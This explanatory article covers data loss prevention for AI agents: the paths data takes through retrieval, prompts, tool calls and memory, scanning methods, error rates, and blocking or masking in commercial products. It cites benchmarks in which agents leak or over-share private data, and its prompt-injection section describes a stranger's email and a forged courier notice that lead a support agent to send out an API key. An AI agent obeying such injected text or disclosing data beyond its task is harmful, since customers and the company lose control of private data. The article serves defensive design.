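# Data loss prevention for AI agents: blocking, masking and alerting on output, memory and retrieved content

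## What data loss prevention is and how an agent moves data

Data loss prevention (DLP) means scanning data, in motion or in storage, for sensitive content and applying a policy when the scan finds some. Sensitive content can be a payment card number, a password, a patient's record or the draft of an unreleased product plan. Depending on the policy, the system may stop the message, replace the sensitive part, or let everything through and notify someone. Companies have run DLP on email and office computers for about twenty years. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model selects actions as well as producing text. It handles the same kinds of data but moves them along paths that the early DLP products did not cover.

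### Origins

EDUCAUSE's *Do You Know Where Your Data Are?*, an early description written for universities, called the technology "outbound content monitoring and filtering" and compared it to a reverse firewall. A device examined traffic just before it left the institution's network. It could report a problem and let the data continue, or stop the data and alert the sender. The better products also detected when someone was about to print a sensitive file, burn it onto a CD or copy it to a flash drive.

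In *Understanding and Selecting a Data Loss Prevention (DLP/CMF/CMP) Solution*, Rich (2007) defines DLP products as those that apply central policies to data at rest (a file of card numbers on the wrong server), in motion (an email or a web upload) and in use (a document being copied to a USB drive). These products were distinctive because they analysed content. They could open a compressed archive, find the document inside it and match one paragraph against a protected text. Rich contrasted content with context, meaning the sender and the recipient, a distinction that matters more for agents than it did for email.

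In all of these cases a person moved the file, and the difficulty was volume. *Data Loss Prevention* (Liu and Kuhn, 2010) puts the daily traffic of a typical enterprise at millions of emails and thousands of file transfers. But there were few ways for data to leave. In IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*, the Gartner analyst Andrew Bales describes the old sequence, in which a user opens information, downloads it and shares it with an outside recipient. He says this no longer holds once agents connect to data sources directly.

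DLP was not a solved problem before agents arrived. *DLP in the AI Era* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Of those who had experienced data loss, 16% said that DLP blocked their most significant incident before data left. This figure probably understates how well DLP works, because a vendor of a rival kind of DLP sponsored the survey and the figure leaves out organisations that reported no loss, some of which may have avoided it because of DLP.

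### A customer-support agent

In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-support agent that can read order records, search the company's internal documents, send email and keep notes on customers between conversations. While working, the agent comes across three pieces of sensitive data. The first is a card number that a clerk typed into the comment field of an order. The second is an API key that an engineer left in an internal guide to the courier's tracking system. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use another company's service. The third is a customer's remark that she is recovering from a hip operation. The card number has a fixed format, the key looks like random characters and the remark is ordinary English, so a scanner will find some of them more easily than others.

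### One turn, step by step

*MemLineage* (2026), a paper on securing agent memory, describes an agent as a host process that runs a chat model in a loop, calling tools and consulting memory between turns. The model only takes in and produces text. The host, which is ordinary software, does everything else, so it is the natural place for a scanner. One turn of the support agent runs as follows.

1. The request arrives. The customer asks where her parcel is and adds that, after her operation, she needs a while to reach the door. The medical remark has crossed from the customer to the company.

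2. Retrieval fetches material that bears on the request. The host searches the order database, the internal documents and the earlier notes, and receives the closest matches. Data crosses in both directions, since the search terms go out and the matches come in. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of agent privacy, point out that the query alone shows which records the agent was after. The matches here include the order with the card number and the courier guide with the API key.

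3. Prompt assembly joins the host's standing instructions, the customer's request and the retrieved content into one text, which the host sends to the model. If an outside provider runs the model, the card number, the key and the remark all leave the shop at this point, before the model has produced a word.

4. The model's output comes back to the host. It is either a reply or a proposed tool call, which consists of the name of a function and the arguments to pass to it. Nothing has yet happened in the outside world. As *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) lays out the roles, the model proposes calls and the agent's runtime executes them. A scan in between can still stop a call.

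5. The host executes the tool call, for instance an email to the courier's depot that asks for a longer wait at the door. The arguments cross to another company. They may combine data from several stores, such as an address from the order record and a remark from the conversation.

6. The tool result, here the depot's answer, enters the next prompt. Text that an outsider wrote now stands beside internal data. The cycle of prompt, output, call and result repeats until the model produces a final reply.

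7. A memory write saves something for later: "recovering from hip operation, slow to answer the door". In the model that *MemLineage* sets out, the host can write such an entry at the user's request, or the agent can write it unprompted as an observation worth keeping. The data crosses from a conversation that will end into a store that will not, and a later retrieval may put it into the prompt for a quite different task.

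8. The reply crosses from the company to the customer.

In many agents, the order of these steps is less fixed. The model may start the search itself, which makes retrieval another tool call, and memory writes can happen at any point. The host may also log every step, which creates another copy of the data that passed through.

With a plain chatbot, an operator could enforce privacy at a single point by filtering the answer. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that this doesn't work for agents, because sensitive data passes through queries, retrieved rows and tool arguments before there is an answer to filter, and data stored in one session can surface in another with a different user. An adversary who controls a tool or can read the logs can get the data without seeing the final reply. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* recommends passing all output paths through the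 same filter, including user-facing replies, messages to other agents, memory writes and audit logs.

Alerts from companies' existing monitoring give a rough idea of which crossings cause trouble today. Express Computer's *Downstream AI data violations more than double* cites figures from the security vendor Netskope in which 87.5% of AI-related alerts concerned users or agents sending sensitive data to an AI application. Another 9.2% concerned AI services returning information that the user or agent had no right to see. Alerts of this second kind rose within a year from an average of 12 to 31 a week per organisation. Their small share is weak evidence that little data moves that way, because a path that nobody scans produces no alerts.

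### Exfiltration, leaks and over-sharing

If the card number turns up in an outgoing email, a content scanner matches it regardless of how it got there. EDUCAUSE counted this as a strength, because the filter could catch the data whether someone had broken into a computer or an employee had emailed the wrong file. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "exfiltration" for both intentional and unintentional transfers, in a control that myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration* reproduces.

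Data loss through agents has several causes, which are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Exfiltration, in the narrower sense, is the deliberate transfer of data to someone not authorised to have it, as when an attacker gets the support agent to email the API key to an outside address. A leak is an accidental transfer, as when the agent answers a question about delivery times by pasting in the whole courier guide, including the key. Over-sharing means sending more than the task needs, often to a recipient who is entitled to the rest of the message. For example, the agent might mention the hip operation to the depot, which needs only the address and the request to wait.

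Over-sharing is the hardest of these to express as a scanning rule, because whether a sentence is proper depends on the message it appears in. Researchers usually treat it as a matter of contextual integrity, the view that whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the setting, the sender, the recipient and the norms between them. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives an office example in which a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate, and the agent also sends the teammate sensitive data.

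Such failures appear to be common. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 everyday workspace tasks across email, documents and other applications, and checked the resulting information flows against disclosure rules specific to each context. Leakage rates in a single run ranged from 32.5% to 94.4%, and even agents that completed the tasks well could break the rules. Because the benchmark is designed to test disclosure, these rates don't show how often agents leak data in daily use, but they make it implausible that attackers are the only risk.

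The distinction also affects how much DLP can achieve. Rich judged the products of 2007 highly effective against mistakes and bad business processes, such as sending medical records to an insurer over an unencrypted connection, but much weaker against a knowledgeable attacker. The same reasoning applies to agents, because someone who leaks a card number by accident leaves it in its usual form, while an attacker can have the agent spell it out in words or split it across messages.

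### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. It works because the host's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved content all reach the model as text in one prompt, and nothing in that text reliably distinguishes an instruction from a quotation. For example, a stranger could write to the shop and tell the support agent to look up the courier guide and send its contents to a given address. The agent can read the guide and send email, so it could leak contents the stranger has no access to. Lahjouji and Colaco list web pages, retrieved documents, tool responses and messages from other agents as carriers of injections, and note that injection benchmarks include data exfiltration as a main class of attack.

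An attacker does not have to phrase the text as a command. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* describes a related attack in which false data can steer the agent's decision, because the agent has to read data to decide anything. A forged notice saying that the courier now requires the API key in every enquiry would lead the agent to send the key. A filter that looks only for suspicious commands could miss this notice, but a scan of the outgoing email could still find the key.

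### Responses and error measures

When a scan finds something, the system can respond in one of three ways:

- To block is to withhold the whole message or action in which the scanner found sensitive data.
- To mask is to replace only the sensitive part and let the rest pass.
- To alert is to let the data pass and record or report the detection.

Every response depends on the scanner being right, and three measures describe how often it is. Recall is the share of sensitive items that the scanner finds. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact sensitive. With TP for sensitive items flagged, FN for sensitive items missed, FP for harmless items flagged and TN for harmless items passed:

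- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

A scanner can have high recall and a low false-positive rate but still have low precision. If the support agent sends 10,000 messages, 100 of which contain sensitive data, a scanner with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags 95 of the sensitive messages and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 95 / 293, or about 32%, so about two in three flags are false alarms. Precision falls further as sensitive messages become rarer, even if the scanner stays the same. A vendor's claim of 95% "accuracy" therefore means little unless the vendor also states which measure it refers to and how common sensitive data was in the test.

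### Why an instruction to the model is not a DLP control

The easiest safeguard to add is a line in the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions, telling it never to reveal card numbers, keys or health information. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* identifies system prompt changes of this kind as the main approach to reducing privacy leakage from agents. AWS, however, lists relying on the model to censor itself as an anti-pattern, because models do produce personal data and credentials, especially when a tool or document has put them into the prompt.

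Several reasons support AWS's position. The instruction is in the same prompt as any text an attacker has placed there, and the two compete. It also comes too late for some crossings, because the host has already run its searches and sent the card number to the model's provider by the time the model processes the instruction. Its results vary between runs. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, leakage was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than in the single run, so some agents withheld data on one attempt and disclosed it on another. Finally, an instruction does not detect leaks, so if the model ignores it, no one receives an alert, no log entry records the failure, and the operator cannot calculate recall.

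A DLP control therefore has to act on the data regardless of what the model generates. Lahjouji and Colaco find the same principle behind the run-time defences they survey, which move enforcement from the model to infrastructure that does not depend on the model behaving correctly. The scanner can still be a language model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* mentions FAN, which filters an agent's inputs and outputs with two firewalls, both implemented as prompts to a language model. Such a filter can make mistakes, and an attacker may try to deceive it too, but the data passes through it, and the host can enforce and record its decision. It may still be worth instructing the agent not to over-share, because a scanner has no pattern to match for information the recipient doesn't need, such as a hip operation mentioned to the depot.

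## How a scanner recognises sensitive data

A scanner can check the form of a text, compare the text with data the shop already knows to be sensitive, or try to work out what the text means. The shop's card number is fairly easy to find by its form, and its API key is easy to find by comparison, but to recognise the remark about a hip operation, the scanner needs some understanding of meaning.

### Patterns and checksums

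A regular expression describes a string by its form, for example "13 to 16 digits, perhaps with spaces between them". The scanner runs the expression over the text and treats every match as a candidate. This is fast, and anyone can see why the scanner flagged something. But many harmless numbers have the same form. For example, the shop's parcel tracking numbers may well have 16 digits.

For card numbers, a checksum removes most of these false candidates. The issuer calculates the last digit from the others, so a scanner can redo the sum. The usual procedure is the Luhn check:

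1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. Where doubling gives more than 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

Payment companies publish the card number 5555 5555 5555 4444 for testing. In the Luhn check, two of the fours stay as they are and two double to 8, which gives 24. Six of the twelve fives stay as they are and add 30. The other six double to 10, whose digits sum to 1, so together they add 6. The total is 60, a multiple of 10, so the number passes. If the last digit were 5, the total would be 61 and the number would fail.

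About one in ten random strings of digits passes the check by chance. If the shop sends 10,000 messages a day, each with a 16-digit tracking number, the check wrongly passes about 1,000 of those numbers. The scanner can reduce these false matches by also requiring the opening digits of a known card issuer, or a word such as "card" nearby.

API keys are harder to recognise because each provider chooses its own format. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a filter to which customers can add their own patterns for things like booking numbers. The shop could add one for the courier's keys if they all start with the same characters. Otherwise the scanner has to look for strings that appear random, which also picks up many harmless ones. A scanner can mistake other identifiers for sensitive data too. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah,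 2026), a benchmark of leaks in multi-agent systems, gives the example of a ticket number, TIC-987-65-4321, whose digits have the form of a US social security number.

Patterns cannot find the hip operation, since it has no fixed form. They also miss data that someone has re-encoded or split into pieces.

### Named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition uses a model trained on text in which names, addresses and similar items are labelled. The model labels each token (a word or part of a word) based on the words around it, then joins neighbouring labels into a span such as a full name.

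A recent example is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, described in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026). It has eight categories, including private persons, account numbers and secrets such as API keys. For each token, it scores 33 labels. Each category has four labels, for the beginning, inside and end of a span and for a span of one token, and the remaining label covers everything else. A decoding step then picks the highest-scoring valid sequence of labels, so that, for example, an address cannot end before it begins. Operators can adjust the decoding step to mark more and longer spans, which raises recall and lowers precision.

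The model relies heavily on the words around a value. De Bourcy and colleagues tested it on about 1,200 examples in which a cue came before the value, as in "This is my home landline number", and on the same number in which the value stood alone. Recall was 0.863 with the cue and 0.584 without it. For phone numbers it fell from 0.919 to 0.318, and for secrets from 0.708 to 0.361. Agents often pass a value in a field of a tool call with no sentence around it, so a score measured on prose may overstate how well such a model works on tool calls. AWS advises against submitting single words or short phrases to its filter.

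Trained models also make some of the same mistakes as patterns. According to its model card, Privacy Filter may miss credentials in new formats and may wrongly flag hashes and sample credentials. Many production systems therefore combine the methods, as *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) explains. Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio, for instance, uses patterns for structured identifiers and a neural model for names and places.

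If the support agent wrote "Mrs Hill is recovering from a hip operation", an entity recogniser would probably find the name, but Privacy Filter has no category for health details such as the operation. Masking the name might be enough in a public document, but depot staff would still know from the parcel who the sentence was about.

### Fingerprints, canaries and labels

The shop already has records of much of what it wants to protect, such as its API keys and customer data, so a scanner can search for those exact values. To avoid keeping a second copy of the data, the scanner stores a fingerprint of each value, a short code computed by a one-way function. It applies the same function to each candidate string in the outgoing text and checks whether the result is in its list of fingerprints. The function should also use a secret key, because there are few enough possible card numbers that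 a thief with the list could otherwise compute all their fingerprints and find which ones match.

This method suits the API key well because it needs no cue or fixed format, and a match means the string really is one of the shop's keys. It misses anything that isn't in the list. A list built from the payment database may not contain the card number, for example, because a clerk typed it into a comment field. Short values also cause false alarms, since a four-digit PIN will match many harmless numbers.

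Fingerprints also work for documents. The scanner stores a code for every run of, say, eight consecutive words in the courier guide. Many codes match if the agent pastes a paragraph of the guide into a reply, but few or none match if it summarises the paragraph. The products that Rich described in 2007 could already match a single paragraph. Back then, a person who wanted to leak a summary had to write it, whereas an agent summarises routinely.

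A canary is a marker value planted only so that a scanner can search for it. The shop could put a false API key in the courier guide or a false customer in the order database. Since nobody has a legitimate reason to send the marker anywhere, a match is almost certainly a real leak. But a canary only shows that someone copied the record containing it. If the agent leaks the real key from the next line without the false one, the scanner finds nothing.

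With sensitivity labels, someone decides what is sensitive before the scan. They mark the courier guide "internal", and the scanner reads that label without analysing the guide's text. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a more thorough version, information-flow control, in which each value keeps its label when the system combines it with other data, and a policy limits where labelled data may go. Labels can cover content that no pattern would match, such as the hip operation, if the customer's notes are labelled.

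Labels fail when nobody applied them or when they are wrong. Someone might have labelled the guide while it was still harmless, before the engineer pasted in the key. Ordinary document labels also get lost when a model rewrites the text, because they are attached to the file and not to the new text. The host could give all the model's output the strictest label in its prompt, but then one confidential note would make the whole conversation confidential. Software also has to enforce the label, which Microsoft's Copilot assistant failed to do in one case.

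### A language model as judge

A scanner can also use a language model, which receives the text and a description of what must stay private, and judges whether the text discloses it. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark of agent privacy, instructs its judge model to count a partial identifier, a paraphrase or an explicitly drawn inference as a disclosure. By this standard, "she'll be on crutches until March" should count as revealing the hip operation, although it shares no important word with the original remark.

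Researchers check such judges against people, often with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Guo and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators on 92.0% of 50 tasks, with a kappa of 0.83. In *MuPPET* (2026), a benchmark of conversations among several people, agreement on 103 samples was between 94.2% and 96.2%. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on more ambiguous responses and found lower agreement. The best single judge agreed with human labels 80.34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.599.

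Guo and colleagues credit much of their judge's accuracy to clear privacy contracts, which specify what is protected in each task. This seems plausible, because checking against a list is easier than deciding what counts as private. However, the samples are small, and some of the difference in accuracy must come from the material being judged.

The judge can also leak data. While developing one for *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) found that it tended to repeat its instructions and write long answers, which risked further disclosure, so they forbade repetition and required a fixed output format. If an outside company runs the judge, the shop also sends that company every text it wants checked.

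### How the methods compare

El Yagoubi and colleagues compared several of these methods on 1,000 segments of text from agent runs. They started with canaries, then added patterns and entity matching for structured identifiers, and finally added a language model as judge.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries only | 1.000 | 0.080 | 0.148 | 0.0% |
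| Canaries, patterns and entities | 0.989 | 0.180 | 0.305 | 0.2% |
| Judge only | 0.941 | 0.926 | 0.933 | 6.2% |
| All of them together | 0.952 | 0.934 | 0.943 | 4.8% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two values. Canaries have perfect precision but 8% recall, so their F1 is 0.148. An ordinary average would be 0.54, which is misleadingly high for a method that misses 92% of leaks. However, F1 treats a missed leak and a false alarm as equally important, and few operators would agree.

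The judge accounts for most of the recall. El Yagoubi and colleagues credited each leak to the simplest method that found it, which attributed 18 leaks to canaries, 24 to patterns and 184, or about 82%, to the judge. In those 184 cases the model had rephrased the sensitive information, so a scanner searching for the original code or figure would find no match. For example, the model wrote that a patient was being treated for diabetes where the record had a diagnostic code, or that a balance exceeded $50,000 where the record had the exact figure.

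It is less clear that combining the methods helps much. If the combined system flags whatever any of its parts flags, it cannot produce fewer false alarms than the judge alone, yet its false-positive rate is lower. The patterns may be able to overrule the judge, or the figures may be mixed up, because elsewhere the paper gives 4.8% as the rate for the judge alone.

The 82% also depends on the mix of data in the benchmark's private records, which contained planted markers, realistic identifiers and facts in plain language. Ahrend and colleagues counted only verbatim leaks, where the model repeats a value from its prompt. They compared rules, a simple word-based classifier, an entity recogniser and a judge, and none was best across all models and settings. A judge may add little when the model outputs a card number unchanged.

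A small language model can detect sensitive data less reliably than a pattern. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested detectors on 560 messages with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. Presidio, which matches these numbers by pattern, found every social security number and 70% of card numbers. The small language model Qwen2.5-3B found only 54.3% of card numbers, though it had found all of them in clean text. However, it labelled many of the missed cards as social security numbers, so a scanner that masks both would have masked more cards than that figure suggests. The model also returned unusable output for 14 messages, so a scanner built on it would need a rule for handling messages without a verdict. The test messages came from 56 templates and only roughly represent how real customers type.

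Larger models do better on text where context matters. *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, an independent evaluation by Uppala (2026), compared detectors on synthetic medical questions containing personal details such as names and account numbers. F1 was 0.273 for Presidio, 0.464 for Privacy Filter and 0.702 for GPT-4o, a general language model. On a synthetic set of more regular identifiers, Privacy Filter scored higher than GPT-4o, at 0.855 to 0.543. So the judge's advantage in *AgentLeak* does not hold for every kind of data.

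Low scores in such tests can come from a disagreement about what to label, as well as from missed data. In Uppala's medical test, Privacy Filter had a recall of 0.818 but a precision of only 0.324, which would mean that about two in three flags were wrong. But de Bourcy and colleagues point out that the data set labels only details about the person asking the question. If a patient mentions her sister's name and the detector flags it, the test counts a false alarm. After further training on a tenth of the data set's training examples, Privacy Filter's token-level F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.962, so much of the original error probably came from this disagreement.

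The same caution applies to *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026), which merged ten data sets and found that eight detectors, including Presidio, all had an F1 below 0.14. About a quarter of the test items were financial-report tags such as revenue and assets, which are not personal data, and a detection counted only if its boundaries and type were both exactly right. To know how a scanner will perform, operators have to test it on their own text, using their own definition of sensitive data.

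### False alarms when leaks are rare

The precision of 0.941 in *AgentLeak* comes from a test set in which about half the segments were leaks, based on the other figures in the table. Precision would be much lower in real traffic, where leaks are rarer. Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 outputs a day and 0.1% of them contain sensitive data. The judge would find 926 of the 1,000 sensitive outputs, but it would also flag 6.2% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or about 61,900, so only about 1.5% of its flags would be correct.

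| Share of outputs that are sensitive | Sensitive outputs | Found by the judge | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 926 | 61,938 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,260 | 61,380 | 13.1% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 92,600 | 55,800 | 62.4% |

The number of real leaks changes from row to row, but the number of false alarms hardly does, because nearly all outputs are harmless in each case. In the 0.1% row, a person who spent one minute on each flag would need over 1,000 hours to review one day's flags. Using 4.8% as the false-positive rate raises precision only to 1.9%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, almost 70 times lower than in the test.

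A stricter threshold reduces false alarms somewhat but misses more leaks. The judge in *AgentLeak* gives a score, and El Yagoubi and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.72. At 0.85, the false-positive rate on their calibration set of 200 segments was 1.2% and recall was 0.787. If 0.1% of a million daily outputs were sensitive, the judge would raise about 12,000 false alarms a day, with a precision of 6%, and would miss 213 leaks a day instead of 74 at 0.72.

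The simpler methods produce far fewer false alarms. Canaries, patterns and entities together would find 180 of the 1,000 leaks and raise about 2,000 false alarms, a precision of 8%. This estimate is uncertain because the test had only about 500 harmless segments. A false-positive rate of 0.2% therefore corresponds to a single false alarm, and the true rate could easily be several times higher.

An operator can also raise the proportion of sensitive outputs among those the judge checks. If the host records which runs of the agent read a customer's notes or an internal guide, it can send only the outputs of those runs to the judge. If 10% of those outputs contain something sensitive, most flags would be correct. However, a leak from a run that the host wrongly classed as harmless would never reach the judge.

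### Sensitive to whom

So far these calculations have assumed that each output either is sensitive or is not. Some ordinary cases don't fit that assumption.

The shop might write to a customer that her refund has gone to the card ending in 4444. The Luhn check can't detect those four digits because it needs the whole number, and a pattern for any four digits would flag every year and many house numbers. AWS says its filter recognises a card number from the last four digits alone, and the instructions in *PrivacyPeek* count partial identifiers as disclosures. But the customer needs the digits to know which card to check, and they tell her nothing new. They are more dangerous if a stranger sees them and another company accepts them over the phone as proof of identity.

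A paraphrased diagnosis is difficult for a different reason, because there is no obvious point at which the wording stops being sensitive. "Recovering from a hip operation" is clearly health information. "Has trouble walking at the moment" reveals part of it, and "please allow two minutes at the door" reveals very little, although it comes from the same fact. When an expert reviewed 100 of the leaks detected in *AgentLeak*, the six disagreements concerned ambiguous paraphrases of medical terms.

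The customer's address is the clearest case. The courier needs it to deliver the parcel, but the customer has reason to complain if the agent sends it to a marketing company. A scanner that examines only the string will treat both messages the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. Detecting addresses more accurately would not fix this. De Bourcy and colleagues mention a version of Privacy Filter that distinguishes private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence, but it would still treat both messages the same way because the customer's address is private whoever receives it.

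Such cases are explained by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory, which researchers use to judge over-sharing. Lahjouji and Colaco note that under this theory, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on more than secrecy. Writers who apply it usually describe a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. Both messages have the same sender, concern the same person and contain the same type of information, an address. The recipient and the terms differ, because the customer gave her address so that the shop could deliver an order.

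To apply this account, a scanner would need to know several things that are not in the text it scans:

- whose data it is, which it could learn from the record the agent read;
- who will receive it and in what role, which takes a directory that connects an email address to, say, the courier's depot;
- what task the agent is carrying out, and for whom;
- on what terms the shop obtained the data;
- which rule applies to that combination.

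The host has much of this information, so a scanner inside the host is better placed than one that receives only the finished message. The scanner should take the purpose from the original request or the host's own records. If it accepted the agent's explanation, the forged notice that the courier now requires an API key would supply both the false instruction and a false purpose for it.

Someone also has to write the rules. For *AgentLeak*, two experts rated whether each field was necessary for each task, and a field was allowed only if both considered it at least probably required. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.75 for corporate tasks to 0.82 for healthcare, so even experts disagreed on some fields. A support agent also receives requests that nobody anticipated. Fixed rules can cover the common flows, such as sending addresses to the courier, and a judge can apply more general rules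 to the rest. For the hip operation, the shop's rule might be that the agent may tell the depot what the driver should do, but not why the customer needs it.

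## Blocking, masking and alerting

Suppose the support agent copies the clerk's comment into an email to the courier's depot: "Mrs Hill paid with card 5555 5555 5555 4444 and needs two minutes to reach the door." The scanner finds the card number. The depot needs only the part about reaching the door.

| Response | What the depot receives | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Nothing | The card number stays in the shop, but the driver doesn't know to wait |
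| Mask | "Mrs Hill paid with card {CARD_NUMBER} and needs two minutes to reach the door." | The driver waits and the number stays in the shop |
| Alert | The whole sentence, including the number | The driver waits, and the shop has a record that the number left |

Blocking, masking and alerting also differ in how they handle sensitive data the scanner misses. If the email went on to mention the hip operation and the scanner didn't recognise it, blocking would still hold that detail back because it stops the whole email, while masking and alerting would let it through.

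To mask sensitive text, the host has to know where it starts and ends. Patterns and entity recognisers supply those positions, but a language model that only scores the whole message does not. If such a model flags a paraphrased diagnosis, the host may only be able to block the message or raise an alert. Masking also has to finish before the text is sent, so it can't be used when a scan runs alongside a streamed reply.

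### How products implement the responses

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails is AWS's filter for text going to and from the models on its Bedrock platform. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes all three responses, which the settings call BLOCK, ANONYMIZE and NONE:

- BLOCK replaces the entire prompt or response with a message that the operator has written in advance.
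- ANONYMIZE replaces each detected item with its type, such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}. Only the filters for sensitive information offer it.
- NONE, also called detect mode, leaves the text alone and returns the detection in a trace, a diagnostic record that comes back with the response.

Operators choose an action for each type of data, with separate settings for prompts and responses. The shop could block API keys, mask card numbers and only detect names. Detect mode records matches but doesn't notify anyone, so the shop would have to build the alert from the trace. AWS presents this mode mainly as a way to test a policy before enforcing it. A reviewer can find false alarms by checking the detections, but to find missed items, someone also has to read messages the filter didn't flag.

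None of these settings would have any effect in the depot example. The email is an argument of a tool call, and AWS states that the filter doesn't evaluate the arguments the model generates for tools or the results that tools return. The shop's host would have to submit the email's text for a separate scan.

Cloudflare's *Set up Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* lists only two actions for AI Gateway, a proxy between an application and its model providers. Flag records the detection, and Block returns an error code that shows whether the sensitive data was in the request or the response. AI Gateway can't mask data, so it either blocks an otherwise harmless message containing one card number or lets it through unchanged.

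Google's Model Armor can produce a masked version of a text, but Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that it doesn't pass the masked text back to the platform in this integration. In blocking mode, Model Armor blocks text that triggers a match, even if the operator wrote a template for masking. The baseline settings for a whole project start in inspect-only mode, so an operator who turns them on and changes nothing else gets detections but no enforcement.

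OpenAI's *Contains PII* describes a check in the Guardrails library that masks personally identifiable information by default. The library can mask users' input but not the model's output, so operators have to switch the check to blocking for output.

LangChain, a framework for building agents, offers four strategies in its *PIIMiddleware*: block, redact, mask and hash. "Redact" replaces the detected data with a type label, and "mask" has the narrower meaning of hiding all but the last few characters. By default, the component checks only the user's messages, not the model's output or tool results, so the card number in the shop's order record would reach the model unchecked.

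A blocked message can still remain in the conversation history. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its library warns developers to add a user's message to the history only after it has passed the check. Otherwise, the application sends the blocked message to the model again on every later turn.

### Forms of masking

A mask can completely remove a value, such as the email address in "Send the return label to j.hill@example.com," or replace it with something the model can use.

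| Form of masking | Text after masking |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Send the return label to . |
| Type label | Send the return label to {EMAIL}. |
| Partial display | Send the return label to j#####@example.com. |
| Keyed hash | Send the return label to email-hash-a1b2c3d4. |
| Consistent pseudonym | Send the return label to p.marsh@example.net. |
| Reversible placeholder | Send the return label to EMAIL_1. |

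**Deletion.** In an example from Google Cloud's *Transformation reference*, a customer's introduction ends "my email address is ." Nothing marks the removed value, so the model may ask the customer for an address that the shop already has, or make one up. Deletion reveals the least, although the surrounding words still show what kind of value is missing.

A type label replaces a sensitive value with its type, such as {EMAIL} for an email address. The label shows that the text contained an address, so the model can still write "we'll send it to your email address". But the model can't distinguish two addresses, because both become {EMAIL}. The label also reveals the type of data it replaced, which matters if the type is itself sensitive, such as a psychiatric diagnosis. The rest of the text may still identify the person. For example, if an order number appears next to {NAME}, anyone who can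 look up the order can find the name.

Masking all but the last four digits of a card number still lets the customer in the refund example recognise her card. But someone who also knows the first six digits, which identify the issuer, has only six of the sixteen left to guess. Of the million possible combinations, one in ten passes the Luhn check, which leaves 100,000 candidates.

A **keyed hash** is a one-way code of the kind used in data fingerprints. The same value always produces the same hash, so the model can tell when two records concern the same customer. It cannot write to her, because nobody can directly turn the hash back into an address.

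Like fingerprints, hashes need a secret key, because outsiders can otherwise recover short or common values by trying every possibility. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the online counselling service BetterHelp sent hashed email addresses to Facebook knowing that Facebook would recover the addresses. Facebook could then tell which of its users had sought counselling. LangChain's hash is deterministic, and the component has no parameter for a key. Even a keyed hash lets a reader follow one customer from record to record.

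A **consistent pseudonym** replaces a value with the same realistic substitute everywhere it appears. Google Cloud offers format-preserving encryption, which keeps the length and character set, so software that expects a five-digit patient number still gets one. In Google Cloud's example, patient 43789 becomes 47222 in two medical records. One has the code for diabetes and the other has codes for a urinary infection and heart disease. A reader can still tell that one person has all three conditions, and someone who knows such a person may be able to identify them.

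An operator can weaken the connection by including another field in the encryption, so that one patient gets different numbers in different contexts, but then the model can't connect her records either. A realistic pseudonym is also risky when the agent can act. If the host doesn't recognise p.marsh@example.net as a substitute, the agent may send Mrs Hill's return label to a stranger.

**Reversible placeholder.** The host keeps a table, often called a vault, that links EMAIL_1 to the real address. The model never receives the table, but it can refer to the value, tell it apart from the one behind EMAIL_2 and use it in a tool call. As with a pseudonym, a reader can see each place where the same value occurs. Encrypted tokens are also reversible, but anyone who obtains the key can decrypt every token they have collected. A numbered or random placeholder contains nothing to decrypt, so an attacker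 would need the vault.

### Emailing an address the model cannot see

The reversible placeholder solves a problem that the other forms do not. The shop wants the agent to email Mrs Hill but doesn't want the model's provider to receive her address. The host can divide the work like this:

1. It fetches the order, replaces the address with EMAIL_1 and records the pair in a table for this session.
2. It sends the model the masked order. The model proposes a call to the email tool with EMAIL_1 as the recipient.
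3. It checks that EMAIL_1 is in this session's table, that it stands for an email address, and that this task permits a message to that person.
4. It inserts the real address and sends the email.
5. It masks the tool's result before the next prompt. A confirmation that reads "sent to j.hill@example.com" would otherwise undo the earlier work.

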